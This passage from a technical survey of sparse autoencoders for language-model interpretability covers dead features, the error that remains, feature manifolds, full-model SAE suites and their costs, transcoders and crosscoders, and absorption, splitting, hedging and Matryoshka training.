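Later results mostly support the auxiliary loss. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports that the loss cut dead features in an SAE on text embeddings from 2,713 of 9,216 to 38, though the number varied a lot between seeds. The Qwen Team used the same loss and reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its SAEs. It also left out activations with extreme norms, which often came from the first token of a text.

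Without a good training recipe, widening an SAE adds mostly dead features. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that tripling the width of SAEs on a late layer of Qwen3-8B, from 16,000 to 49,000 features, raised the dead share from 77.4% to 89.4% and increased the number of live features by only about 40%. At the original width, scoring features by the angle between the activation and the feature's direction, which removes the advantage of long activations, left 28.2% dead. These runs lasted only 50 million tokens. Since the Qwen Team reports almost no dead features for the same model, the high rates probably reflect the training recipe more than a limit on how many features the layer can support.

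In some models, features are dead before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced this to activations with a large mean. At the start, a feature's encoder value is the sum of two parts:

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

Here w is the feature's random starting direction and μ is the mean activation. The first part is the same on every token. If it is negative enough, the second part never raises the total above zero, and the feature never fires. Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. In a test on 100,000 tokens, they predict that this mechanism kills a share Φ(−4.26/γ) of the features, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is almost none at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15.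 TopK kills many more, because the features best aligned with the mean fill the k available slots on every token. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ correlated strongly with the death rates, with rank correlations of 0.82 for the first mechanism and 0.89 for TopK.

The auxiliary loss helps little when γ is very high. It also passes through a ReLU, so it gives no signal to a feature whose encoder value is always negative. Subtracting the mean before training removes the cause. On the protein model ESM3, an SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts with this correction, while one with 8,192 features captured 73 without it. The problem was worst in models of proteins and images. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried, so a large mean is unlikely to explain most of the dead features in Anthropic's widest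 dictionary.

Some features counted as "dead" may detect rare concepts. A feature that correctly detected a concept appearing on average once in 10 million tokens would have a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of that size. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations, the dead features that remained at low L0 despite an auxiliary loss still fired occasionally. *SynthSAEBench* attributes them to poor solutions found in training, not to rare concepts. A count of dead features alone can't distinguish between these two causes.

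### The error that remains

The floor in OpenAI's formula means that some error would remain no matter how wide the dictionary was. Koriagin and colleagues also fitted a floor for their layer of Llama, which corresponds to an FVU of about 0.24 at an L0 of 32. Gao and colleagues suggested that part of an activation might be noise with no sparse structure.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error vector from the original activation. They call the part of the error that the map predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. If a dictionary merely lacks a direction for some concept, its error on that concept lies along the missing direction, and a linear map can recover much of it. They therefore expect linear error to contain features that a wider dictionary could still learn.

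About half of the error was linear. The linear share ranged from 15% to 72% across the SAEs tested and fell as dictionaries grew wider. At the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a given L0 while the width increased many times over, though it fell a little at some other layers. Larger SAEs also mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. A slower, more accurate way of choosing the feature activations reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Both kinds of error hurt the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

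These results are good evidence that widening alone does not remove nonlinear error at those middle layers, but weaker evidence about what causes it. An SAE is itself a nonlinear function, so it can produce nonlinear error, for example by activating the wrong feature, even if the model represents every concept linearly. The differences between the two new SAEs were also small.

### Curved features

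Some of the error may come from concepts that do not fit a single direction. The day of the week, for example, could be a position on a circle, which takes up two dimensions. An SAE can reconstruct points on a circle with four features, one for each direction along two axes, or with dozens that each fire on a short arc. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) showed that using dozens can slightly lower a ReLU SAE's loss, because fewer features are then active at a time. If the concept is common, this may reduce the loss more than learning a new but rare concept would. A wider SAE would then use its extra features to cover the same circle more finely.

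Their model of this trade-off depends on two numbers. The frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a concept that has n features is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the width N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1 + β) / (1 + α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many concepts. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common concept was curved. When β was far smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million features found 3 million concepts.

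Nobody knows α or β for a real language model, but Michaud and colleagues also report evidence against the worst case. Every point in the circle example is equally far from the centre, whereas real features vary in strength. When the researchers let the strength vary, the SAEs stopped improving after about two features per dimension. An SAE that covers curved concepts finely should also have many features with nearly identical directions, but the researchers found few of these in Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features with a near-duplicate, but in the one dictionary they checked closely, the duplicates were dead. Curved concepts therefore probably do not take up most of the width in those dictionaries.

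The sparsity penalty also affects whether a wider dictionary produces more features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested small networks trained on a task that limits how many meaningful features they can have. The measured number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew when the L1 penalty was strong enough, but kept rising at every width tested when the penalty was weak.

Curvature may still affect the reconstruction error, even if it doesn't use up much of an SAE's width. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs at all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Widening the SAE helped less at layers where the activations form a surface that is more curved or has more dimensions. In separate tests on 150 artificial surfaces, the number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell with width, while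 curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width. SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

The evidence from the Gemma models is less clean, because most layers had only two SAE widths and the wider SAEs trained for longer. The fitted floors come from only six layers. Still, the differences between layers matter for anyone relying on OpenAI's formula. Gao and colleagues fitted it five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, and the benefit of widening reaches a peak at that depth in the Gemma models. The benefit is low around the middle, where Templeton and colleagues chose to study Sonnet because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

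## Covering every layer and component of a model

The two large dictionaries of 2024 each covered a single layer, one in Claude 3 Sonnet and one in GPT-4. A dictionary for one layer can show what the model represents at that point, but not how earlier layers produced it or what later layers do with it. To follow a computation through a model, researchers need dictionaries at many layers and sites. Several teams have built sets of these dictionaries by repeating one training procedure hundreds of times.

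### From text to a trained SAE

Researchers first choose the text that the language model will read. Lieberum and colleagues chose text similar to the pretraining data of Google's first Gemma models. Their SAEs degraded the model's predictions least on formulaic mathematics problems. The predictions suffered most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings, possibly because the training text was mostly English.

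SAEs for reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, need training text that includes such reasoning. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, one trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. Goodfire found that the mix of active features shifts strongly between the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer, so an SAE trained only on web pages would probably miss much of what matters in the reasoning.

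The language model then processes the text while a program records its activations. The model doesn't have to generate any text at this stage, so it can process many tokens at once. In Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a machine with eight GPUs recorded activations for 14,000 tokens per second from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Ten such machines can cover 3 billion tokens in six hours. One machine running at 100 tokens per second would need almost a year. The software is fast partly because it cuts up long documents and packs unrelated ones together, so Goodfire also had to track which token each activation came from.

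Lieberum and colleagues saved their activations to disk, about 20 pebibytes (over 20,000 terabytes) in all, instead of rerunning the model for each SAE. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Stored activations also let them try several sparsity levels and retrain SAEs at will. Regenerating makes more sense for a team that is short of disk space or already knows every setting it wants.

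Neighbouring tokens in a document have related activations, so Lieberum and colleagues shuffled the activations before training. They shuffled within buckets of about a million, each enough for roughly 250 training batches. They guessed that a more thorough shuffle would make little difference, but didn't test this.

They also divided all the activations at a site by one fixed number, chosen to make the average squared length 1. Raw lengths can differ between layers and sites by several orders of magnitude, and the squared error grows with the square of the length. If one layer's activations are 100 times as long as another's, the same relative error produces a squared error 10,000 times as large, and λ would have to be 10,000 times as large to keep the same balance between error and sparsity. Normalising lets researchers reuse the same settings throughout the model. After training, they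 rescale the SAE's weights so that it accepts raw activations.

Training one SAE with 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens would take about 24 hours on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, based on a measured 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers with three sites each, so training one SAE per site at that speed would occupy the eight chips for about four months. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at several sparsity levels for each site. Reading the data can also slow training, because one SAE needs more than a gibibyte per second from disk, so the team had SAEs for the same site share a single stream of data.

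### What one model costs

The sizes that *Qwen-Scope* gives for Qwen3.5-27B are enough to estimate the cost of covering a whole model. Each activation has 5,120 numbers, each dictionary has 81,920 features, and the model has 64 layers. The encoder and decoder each need one weight for every pair of number and feature:

2 × 5,120 × 81,920 ≈ 0.84 billion parameters per SAE

64 × 0.84 billion ≈ 54 billion parameters for all layers

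That is twice as many parameters as the model has, for one site and one sparsity level. The Qwen Team released SAEs at two sparsity levels, for a total of about 107 billion parameters. Adding SAEs for the attention and MLP outputs would roughly triple that total.

By a common rule of thumb, running a network takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes six. At those rates, running Qwen3.5-27B takes about 54 billion operations per token, and training one full set of SAEs takes about 320 billion. Software that skips inactive features can reduce the training figure considerably.

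At two bytes per number, the activations for a billion tokens take up about 10 terabytes per layer, or 655 terabytes for all 64 layers. With the four bytes per number and 8 billion tokens that Gemma Scope used for most of its SAEs, this model's activations would take up more than 10 petabytes.

Storage depends on the length of the activations, not directly on the number of parameters. Goodfire's recording of one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking took about 33 terabytes for 3 billion tokens after compression, or about 11 terabytes per billion tokens. This is close to the figure for the Qwen model, although Kimi K2 has 37 times as many parameters.

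### The open suites

Building Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. It includes more than 2,000 SAEs, counting each sparsity level separately. Even so, it covers only three of Gemma 2 27B's 46 layers, and only in the residual stream.

McDougall and colleagues closed that gap with Gemma Scope 2. For every layer of the five Gemma 3 models, they trained 24 SAEs, one for each combination of three sites, two widths, two sparsity levels, and base or chat-tuned model. Counting the multi-layer dictionaries discussed below, they stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters.

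Qwen-Scope has 544 SAEs with about 250 billion parameters in total, by the arithmetic above. Llama Scope, an earlier suite, has 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. In the smallest project, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 14 GPUs to train SAEs for the chat-tuned Qwen3 models on 5 to 9 billion tokens per model. They covered only the first nine of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers.

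| Suite | Largest model with every layer covered | Sites | Training text | Widths at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | all three | private | 16,000 and 131,000 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | all three | public | 32,000 and 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 27B | all three | private, plus public chat prompts | 16,000 and 256,000 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | residual stream | private | 32,000 and 128,000 |
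| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3-4B | all three | public | 16,000 |

The widths are for the model named in each row. Public training text matters for replication because outsiders can only approximate the training text for the Gemma and Qwen-Scope suites.

A suite that covers every layer may still perform poorly at some of them. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream and MLP outputs preserved the model's performance well in the first two layers, much less well in the next few, and better again in later layers. At one early attention output, their wider SAEs explained unusually little of the variance at both sparsity levels.

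The teams also differ on which site is hardest to reconstruct. In both Gemma suites, using reconstructions of the residual stream harmed predictions most, while He and colleagues got their worst results on attention outputs. The teams studied different models and may also have used different measures. He and colleagues describe their measure as the share of the model's original performance that the reconstruction recovers. If their baseline is performance with the activation removed entirely, their scores for residual-stream SAEs are too high, as the score for OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE was.

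### From base models to chat models

Developers usually train a base model on ordinary text and then train it further to hold conversations. Training separate SAEs for the chat version would double the compute, so Lieberum and colleagues tested whether the base model's SAEs also work on the chat model. They had the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses and replaced its residual-stream activations with SAE reconstructions. SAEs trained on the base model raised the prediction loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model.

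The base SAEs looked worse when measured by FVU. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. The test was also fairly easy, because even the chat model's SAEs were trained on ordinary documents placed between chat markers, not on conversations. Both sets of SAEs could be missing a feature that matters only when the model refuses a request, without much effect on the average loss.

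For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues continued training each base SAE on responses that the chat model had written to prompts from public conversation datasets. This takes less training than starting from scratch and lets researchers compare each feature with its earlier version. Unlike McDougall's team, He and colleagues trained on the chat models from the start, but they used educational web pages, which contain few conversations. The Qwen Team used base models except for Qwen3.5-27B. None of these teams compared the approaches on the same model, so it isn't clear how much conversation data an SAE for a chat model needs.

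### Longer stretches of text

A single-token SAE with an L0 of 100 gives researchers 50,000 feature activations to read for a 500-token conversation turn, many of them about punctuation or particular words. In June 2026, Anthropic reported on SAEs that instead take the residual stream averaged over a whole user or assistant turn, which would leave about 100 active features.

In one example, the assistant wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest single-token features were about arithmetic and digits, while the strongest turn-level feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the turn-level features as a complete description 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time with turn-level features, compared with 95% with single-token features, which often record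 the exact words.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to ordinary documents, divided into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. One SAE reconstructs a chunk's average activation. Another predicts the neighbouring chunk's average activation, which should favour the shared topic over the exact wording. A third does both. All three were trained on a billion tokens at one layer of Qwen3.5-9B.

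In a blind test, 34.8% of the features in the SAE that reconstructs averages represented a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Some difference is expected because one word has little influence on an average over hundreds of tokens. Averaging also hides where in the text a concept appeared, so these SAEs are better suited to searching and summarising than to tracing a computation.

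### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a small network called a router that sends each token to a few of them. The layer then adds up their weighted outputs. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

A residual-stream SAE works on mixture-of-experts models without changes, and its size doesn't depend on the number of experts. Residual-stream activations in Qwen3-30B-A3B and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B both have 2,048 dimensions, so an SAE with 32,000 features is the same size for both. However, the larger model may represent many more concepts, and the Qwen Team also released SAEs with 128,000 features for its mixture-of-experts models.

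The residual stream doesn't show which experts contributed to it. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, tested whether that information would help an SAE. They studied one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, where the router chooses 8 of 128 experts for each token. Their SAE has a separate dictionary of 512 features for each expert and uses only the chosen experts' dictionaries. On each token, 8 × 512 = 4,096 of its 65,536 features are therefore available, and at most 32 can fire, four per chosen expert.

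After 10 million training tokens, this SAE, which had one small dictionary for each of the 128 experts, explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' weighted outputs. Another SAE with the same number of parameters used one large dictionary for whichever expert the router ranked first, another for the second, and so on. It explained 48.1%, even though it had 16 times as many features available for each token. When the researchers kept the 128 small dictionaries but randomly reassigned them to experts for every text, the explained variance fell to 38.7%.

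Knowing which expert produced an output helps the SAE, at least early in training. This is partly because each expert can write into at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions, which narrows down the possible outputs before the SAE has learned anything. Bistras and Johnson did not measure how much of the gain this explains. They also did not check whether the features were interpretable, or compare the results with an ordinary SAE on the combined output. The expert-based SAE took at least 10% longer to train than the alternative with large dictionaries, and the results come from only one layer of one model.

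### Concepts spread over several layers

If every layer has its own SAE, the same concept can appear in many of them. The residual stream carries information forward, so if layer 10 detects French text, the SAEs for layers 11, 12 and 13 may each have a French feature too, and researchers have to match these features. In the opposite problem, cross-layer superposition, several layers each hold part of a concept, so no single SAE captures all of it.

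A crosscoder is one dictionary trained on the activations of several layers joined end to end. It can have a single feature for French, with a separate decoder direction for each layer. McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders on four layers of each Gemma 3 model, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. In these crosscoders, each feature reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones, so it can't use a later layer's activations to reconstruct an earlier layer's.

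Transcoders address a different gap. SAEs on either side of an MLP show which features go in and which come out, but not how the MLP gets from one to the other. A transcoder learns to imitate the MLP through sparse features. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but its input x is the activation entering the MLP, and training compares its result ŷ with the MLP's output y:

reconstruction error = ‖y − ŷ‖²

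The advantage is that researchers can calculate how features in different layers affect one another. Suppose feature A in an early layer has activation f_A and decoder direction d_A, and feature B in a later layer has encoder weights e_B. If researchers hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, A directly adds

f_A × (e_B · d_A)

to the encoder value of B. With an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.5, A adds 1. The sum is exact for the transcoder, but the MLP may reach the same output in another way.

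An MLP's output may also depend partly on its input in a simple linear way, and a transcoder would otherwise spend features on imitating that part. A skip transcoder handles it with one extra table of weights:

ŷ = W_dec f + W_skip x + b_dec

McDougall and colleagues found that this lowered the FVU at a given L0.

A cross-layer transcoder covers all the MLPs in a model together. Each feature reads the activation entering one MLP and helps predict the output of that MLP and every later one. If several MLPs in a row strengthen the same concept, one feature can account for all of them. In 2025, Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces particular answers. The method graphs the features active on a prompt and removes those that contribute little to the output.

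McDougall and colleagues tried the same method on Gemma 3 1B. On the prompt they show, cross-layer features accounted for more of the influence on the output than the same number of features from single-layer transcoders. Graphs with fewer features are easier to read, but the model may not compute its answer in so few steps.

### Why cross-layer transcoders are expensive

In a model with L layers, features that read from the first layer need decoder weights for all L MLPs. Features that read from the second need them for L − 1, and so on. The total number of decoders is

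L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1) / 2

A cross-layer transcoder for a 64-layer model would need 2,080 decoders, while separate transcoders would need 64. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of decoders in a cross-layer transcoder. With the dimensions of Qwen3.5-27B and 81,920 features per layer, a cross-layer transcoder would have about 900 billion parameters, compared with 54 billion for separate SAEs.

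The computation grows in the same way if the program multiplies every feature's activation by all its decoder weights. Nearly all those activations are zero, so McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels, routines that skip the zeros. The computation then grows only roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of weights that the chips must hold in memory, so the researchers sharded the decoder, dividing its weights among many chips. The usual alternative is to give each chip a full copy of the weights and a different share of the data, but the chips would then have to combine their updates for all the weights at every step, which is slow.

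McDougall and colleagues also saved time by starting from single-layer SAEs they had already trained. When they simply joined features from different layers, they got many duplicate features. Their revised program goes through the layers in order and, whenever it picks a feature, rules out the most similar ones in later layers. They start training with a high target L0 and lower it over 50,000 steps.

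In one crosscoder, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their initial values during training. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer features are good approximations of the features in a multi-layer dictionary. But training may have settled near its starting point, and only a comparison with a random initialization could rule that out. Even with these efficiency measures, the researchers trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

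### How much of the largest models the public can inspect

Public suites cover every layer of models with up to 35 billion parameters, and all three sites in models with up to 27 billion. Coverage of larger models is much thinner. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* extended public SAEs to a 70-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, appears to be the largest model with openly released SAEs. The file names on Goodfire's download page, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, suggest that the release covers only layer 37 of R1's 61 layers. Few outside researchers can run R1, so Goodfire also published the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

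Goodfire has shown features from its SAE for the larger Kimi K2 Thinking but apparently hasn't released the SAE. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3, introduced in mid-2026, is even larger. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1 and 80 times as many as the largest model with SAEs at every layer.

Disk space alone doesn't explain this gap. Recording all 61 layers of Kimi K2 the way Goodfire recorded one would take about 2 petabytes, a tenth of what Gemma Scope stored. Covering rare concepts would require more tokens and therefore more disk space, though, since a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear only about 300 times in Goodfire's 3 billion.

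Outsiders can't train SAEs on closed models because they have no access to the activations. Anthropic has used SAE features to study the behaviour of its own model, Claude Opus 4.6. It has not published the dictionaries for its Claude models, so outside researchers can't check how good they are.

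## Features that split, absorb one another or merge

The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. A dictionary can often do better on both by mixing concepts that tend to occur together. Researchers have described four faults of this kind.

| Fault | Example | Main cause | Worse in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | the "starts with S" feature is silent on "short" | sparsity | wide dictionaries |
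| Splitting | "starts with L" becomes separate features for "l" and "L" | sparsity | wide dictionaries |
| Composition | "blue square" replaces "blue" and "square" | sparsity | wide dictionaries |
| Hedging | the "music" feature contains some "jazz" | reconstruction error | narrow dictionaries |

### How one feature absorbs another

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" by two perpendicular directions of length 1. The word "short" starts with S, so the second concept never appears without the first. With "starts with S" as the first coordinate and "short" as the second, the token "sun" has the activation (1, 0) and the token "short" has (1, 1).

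A dictionary with one direction for each concept needs both features to reconstruct "short". A dictionary that stores both concepts in the "short" feature needs only one:

separate: (1, 1) = 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), with a total strength of 2

absorbed: (1, 1) = 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), with a total strength of 1.41

The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the absorbed version is sparser. It works only if the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short". Encoder weights of (1, −1) achieve this because they give 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short".

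Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this fault and proved that the loss favours it. Let s be the "starts with S" direction and w the "short" direction, and let δ run from 0 (separate features) to 1 (full absorption). The two features have these weights:

encoder: e₁ = s − δw, e₂ = w

decoder: d₁ = s, d₂ = w + δs

On the word "short", the feature activations are 1 − δ and 1, so the reconstruction is

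(1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w

This is exact for every δ. If "short" makes up a share p of tokens and other S words a share q, the two features' average total strength is

p(2 − δ) + q

The L1 penalty is proportional to this total, so it falls steadily as δ rises, and training moves towards full absorption. In the proof, d₂ can be longer than 1. Directions are usually fixed at length 1, which makes the reduction smaller, but the penalty still falls until δ = 1.

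TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but absorption lets another feature be active instead, which improves reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a BatchTopK SAE on artificial activations.

Their other artificial tests suggest that absorption is often partial. When the narrower concept sometimes appeared without the broader one, the broad feature still fired on inputs with both, but at 0.67 instead of 1. When the broad concept varied in strength, one merged direction couldn't represent two strengths that varied separately, so the broad feature fired weakly to correct the total.

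### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B using first letters, because they could check a word's first letter on every token. They gave the model a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on one direction in the activation. They compared the probe with the best-matching feature in each Gemma Scope SAE of 16,000 or 65,000 features. None of the SAEs did as well as the probes.

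In one layer-3 SAE, a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the feature's firings that are on S words) and recall (the share of S words on which it fires), and a perfect score is 1. The feature did not fire on "short", but a feature for variants of that word did. The "short" feature was about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe as the main feature was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

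Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the "short" feature was carrying the spelling information for that word.

They measured how often this happens with

absorption rate = clear cases of absorption / tokens that the probe classifies correctly

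In a clear case, all the main features for the letter are inactive, and one other feature that points partly along the probe's direction has by far the largest effect on the answer. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate varied widely between letters and was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) later ran the first-letter test on a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40, and found an absorption rate of 0.49.

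The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores main features that fire weakly and cases where several features share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer. However, spelling is especially prone to absorption, since a token always determines its first letter. Broader concepts such as deception have looser links to narrower ones, so their features may have fewer gaps.

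Even a few gaps would matter in a feature used to detect deception, because someone examining the texts that activate it most strongly would not see the ones it misses. The Arabic feature described earlier may have had such gaps, since another feature fired in its place on the Arabic prefix for "the".

In SAEs with a high L0, the letter features missed fewer words but fired on more of the wrong ones. Average F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half.

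### Splitting and composition

In absorption, a broad feature remains but fails to fire on some of its cases, whereas in splitting, narrower features replace the broad one and divide up its cases. Chanin and colleagues found that one layer-0 SAE had separate features for words starting with lower-case "l" and upper-case "L", rather than a single feature for both.

Researchers detected splits by adding features to a classifier one at a time and counting a split whenever an extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03. In a typical split, the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. Splitting does less harm than absorption because the two L features together still cover the whole concept. But a researcher has to find both, and the dictionary has no feature for the broad concept even if the model uses it.

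Composition can happen even when the concepts are independent. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine features, one for each combination, need only one active at a time. For a blue square, the total strength then falls from 2 to 1.41, as it did for "short". The number of combinations grows quickly (100 colours and 100 shapes would make 10,000), so a wide dictionary has more room for composed features. The "French question" direction in the first section was a composed feature.

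### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary has less room for combinations and special cases, but it can have too few features for the concepts in the data. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies this problem.

Suppose 30% of texts are about music but not jazz, 10% are about jazz, and the rest are about neither. Jazz texts are also about music, so their activation in (music, jazz) coordinates is (1, 1). Other music texts have (1, 0). The dictionary has room for one feature. The correct music direction, (1, 0), leaves a squared error of 1 on jazz texts, or an average of 0.10 over all texts. The best single direction is about (0.96, 0.29), which lowers the average to 0.07. The SAE therefore learns a music feature that includes part of the jazz direction.

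A stronger L1 penalty doesn't fix this, because the mixed feature fires on the same texts as a pure one. If two concepts occur together less often than chance, the feature for one contains a negative amount of the other. Independent concepts don't mix in the feature, though the decoder's offset still contains part of the missing concept. An L0 that is too low also mixes correlated concepts, as described earlier, but hedging comes from having too few features in the dictionary.

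To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If an old feature contained part of a concept that now had its own feature, training should remove that part from the old feature. They measured how far the old directions shifted along the new ones, then subtracted the shift along 64 random directions.

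The result was much higher for dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but it remained above zero at 65,536 features, the largest size they tried. In one case they added a single feature, which tracked CSS stylesheets in web pages after training. The existing feature that changed most tracked "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to stylesheets.

The trend with width is convincing, but the values above zero in the widest dictionaries are weaker evidence. Random directions are an imperfect control because activations vary more in some directions than in others, and that alone could make two training runs diverge along the new features.

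### Whether dictionaries contain canonical units

If narrow dictionaries mix concepts and wide ones split or combine them, there may be no width at which an SAE finds the right set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs can find such a set. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no units are missing) and atomic (no unit can be broken into smaller ones).

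"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether SAE dictionaries are complete by moving features between them, a method called stitching. The experiments used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two Gemma Scope SAEs. If adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one improves reconstruction, the smaller one was missing information that the feature captures. If reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already captured that information, and the added feature counts it twice.

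Testing every combination of features would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted them by similarity. In GPT-2, features from the larger SAE usually improved the smaller one when their cosine similarity to all of its features was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the features in the 1,536-feature SAE were new. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and the closest feature in the 768-feature SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The researchers swapped overlapping features in groups, removing the old versions as they added the new ones. They gradually turned the 768-feature SAE into one with 12,288 features, and reconstruction improved on average at each stage. Some features from a larger SAE resembled several features in the smaller one, which suggested that they combined those features.

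One study tested whether features are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 "meta-features" and used an average of four to reconstruct each direction, explaining 55% of the variance in the directions. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein down into scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's meta-features, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

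The stitching results are good evidence that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. The meta-SAE results are harder to interpret. GPT-2 may have a real Einstein direction that lies close to its scientist direction because the concepts are related. A meta-SAE could then describe Einstein partly as "scientist" even if GPT-2 doesn't build the Einstein concept from simpler ones. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advised researchers to try several SAE widths and choose the one that suits the task.

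### Matryoshka training

Bussmann and colleagues tried to get broad and narrow features into one dictionary. They arrange the features in a fixed order and train several nested prefixes, each of which must reconstruct the activation alone. They named the method after Russian nesting dolls. With five prefixes, and leaving out the auxiliary loss for dead features, the loss is

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖² + ‖x − x̂₄‖² + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

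In their main test, x̂₁ used the first 2,048 features, x̂₂ the first 6,144, and so on through 14,336 and 30,720 to all 65,536.

Suppose the "starts with S" feature is in the first prefix and the "short" feature comes later. On the activation (1, 1), the first prefix has a squared error of 1 if the "starts with S" feature fires and 2 if it doesn't. Absorption is now penalized, even though the full dictionary could reconstruct "short" perfectly.

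On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
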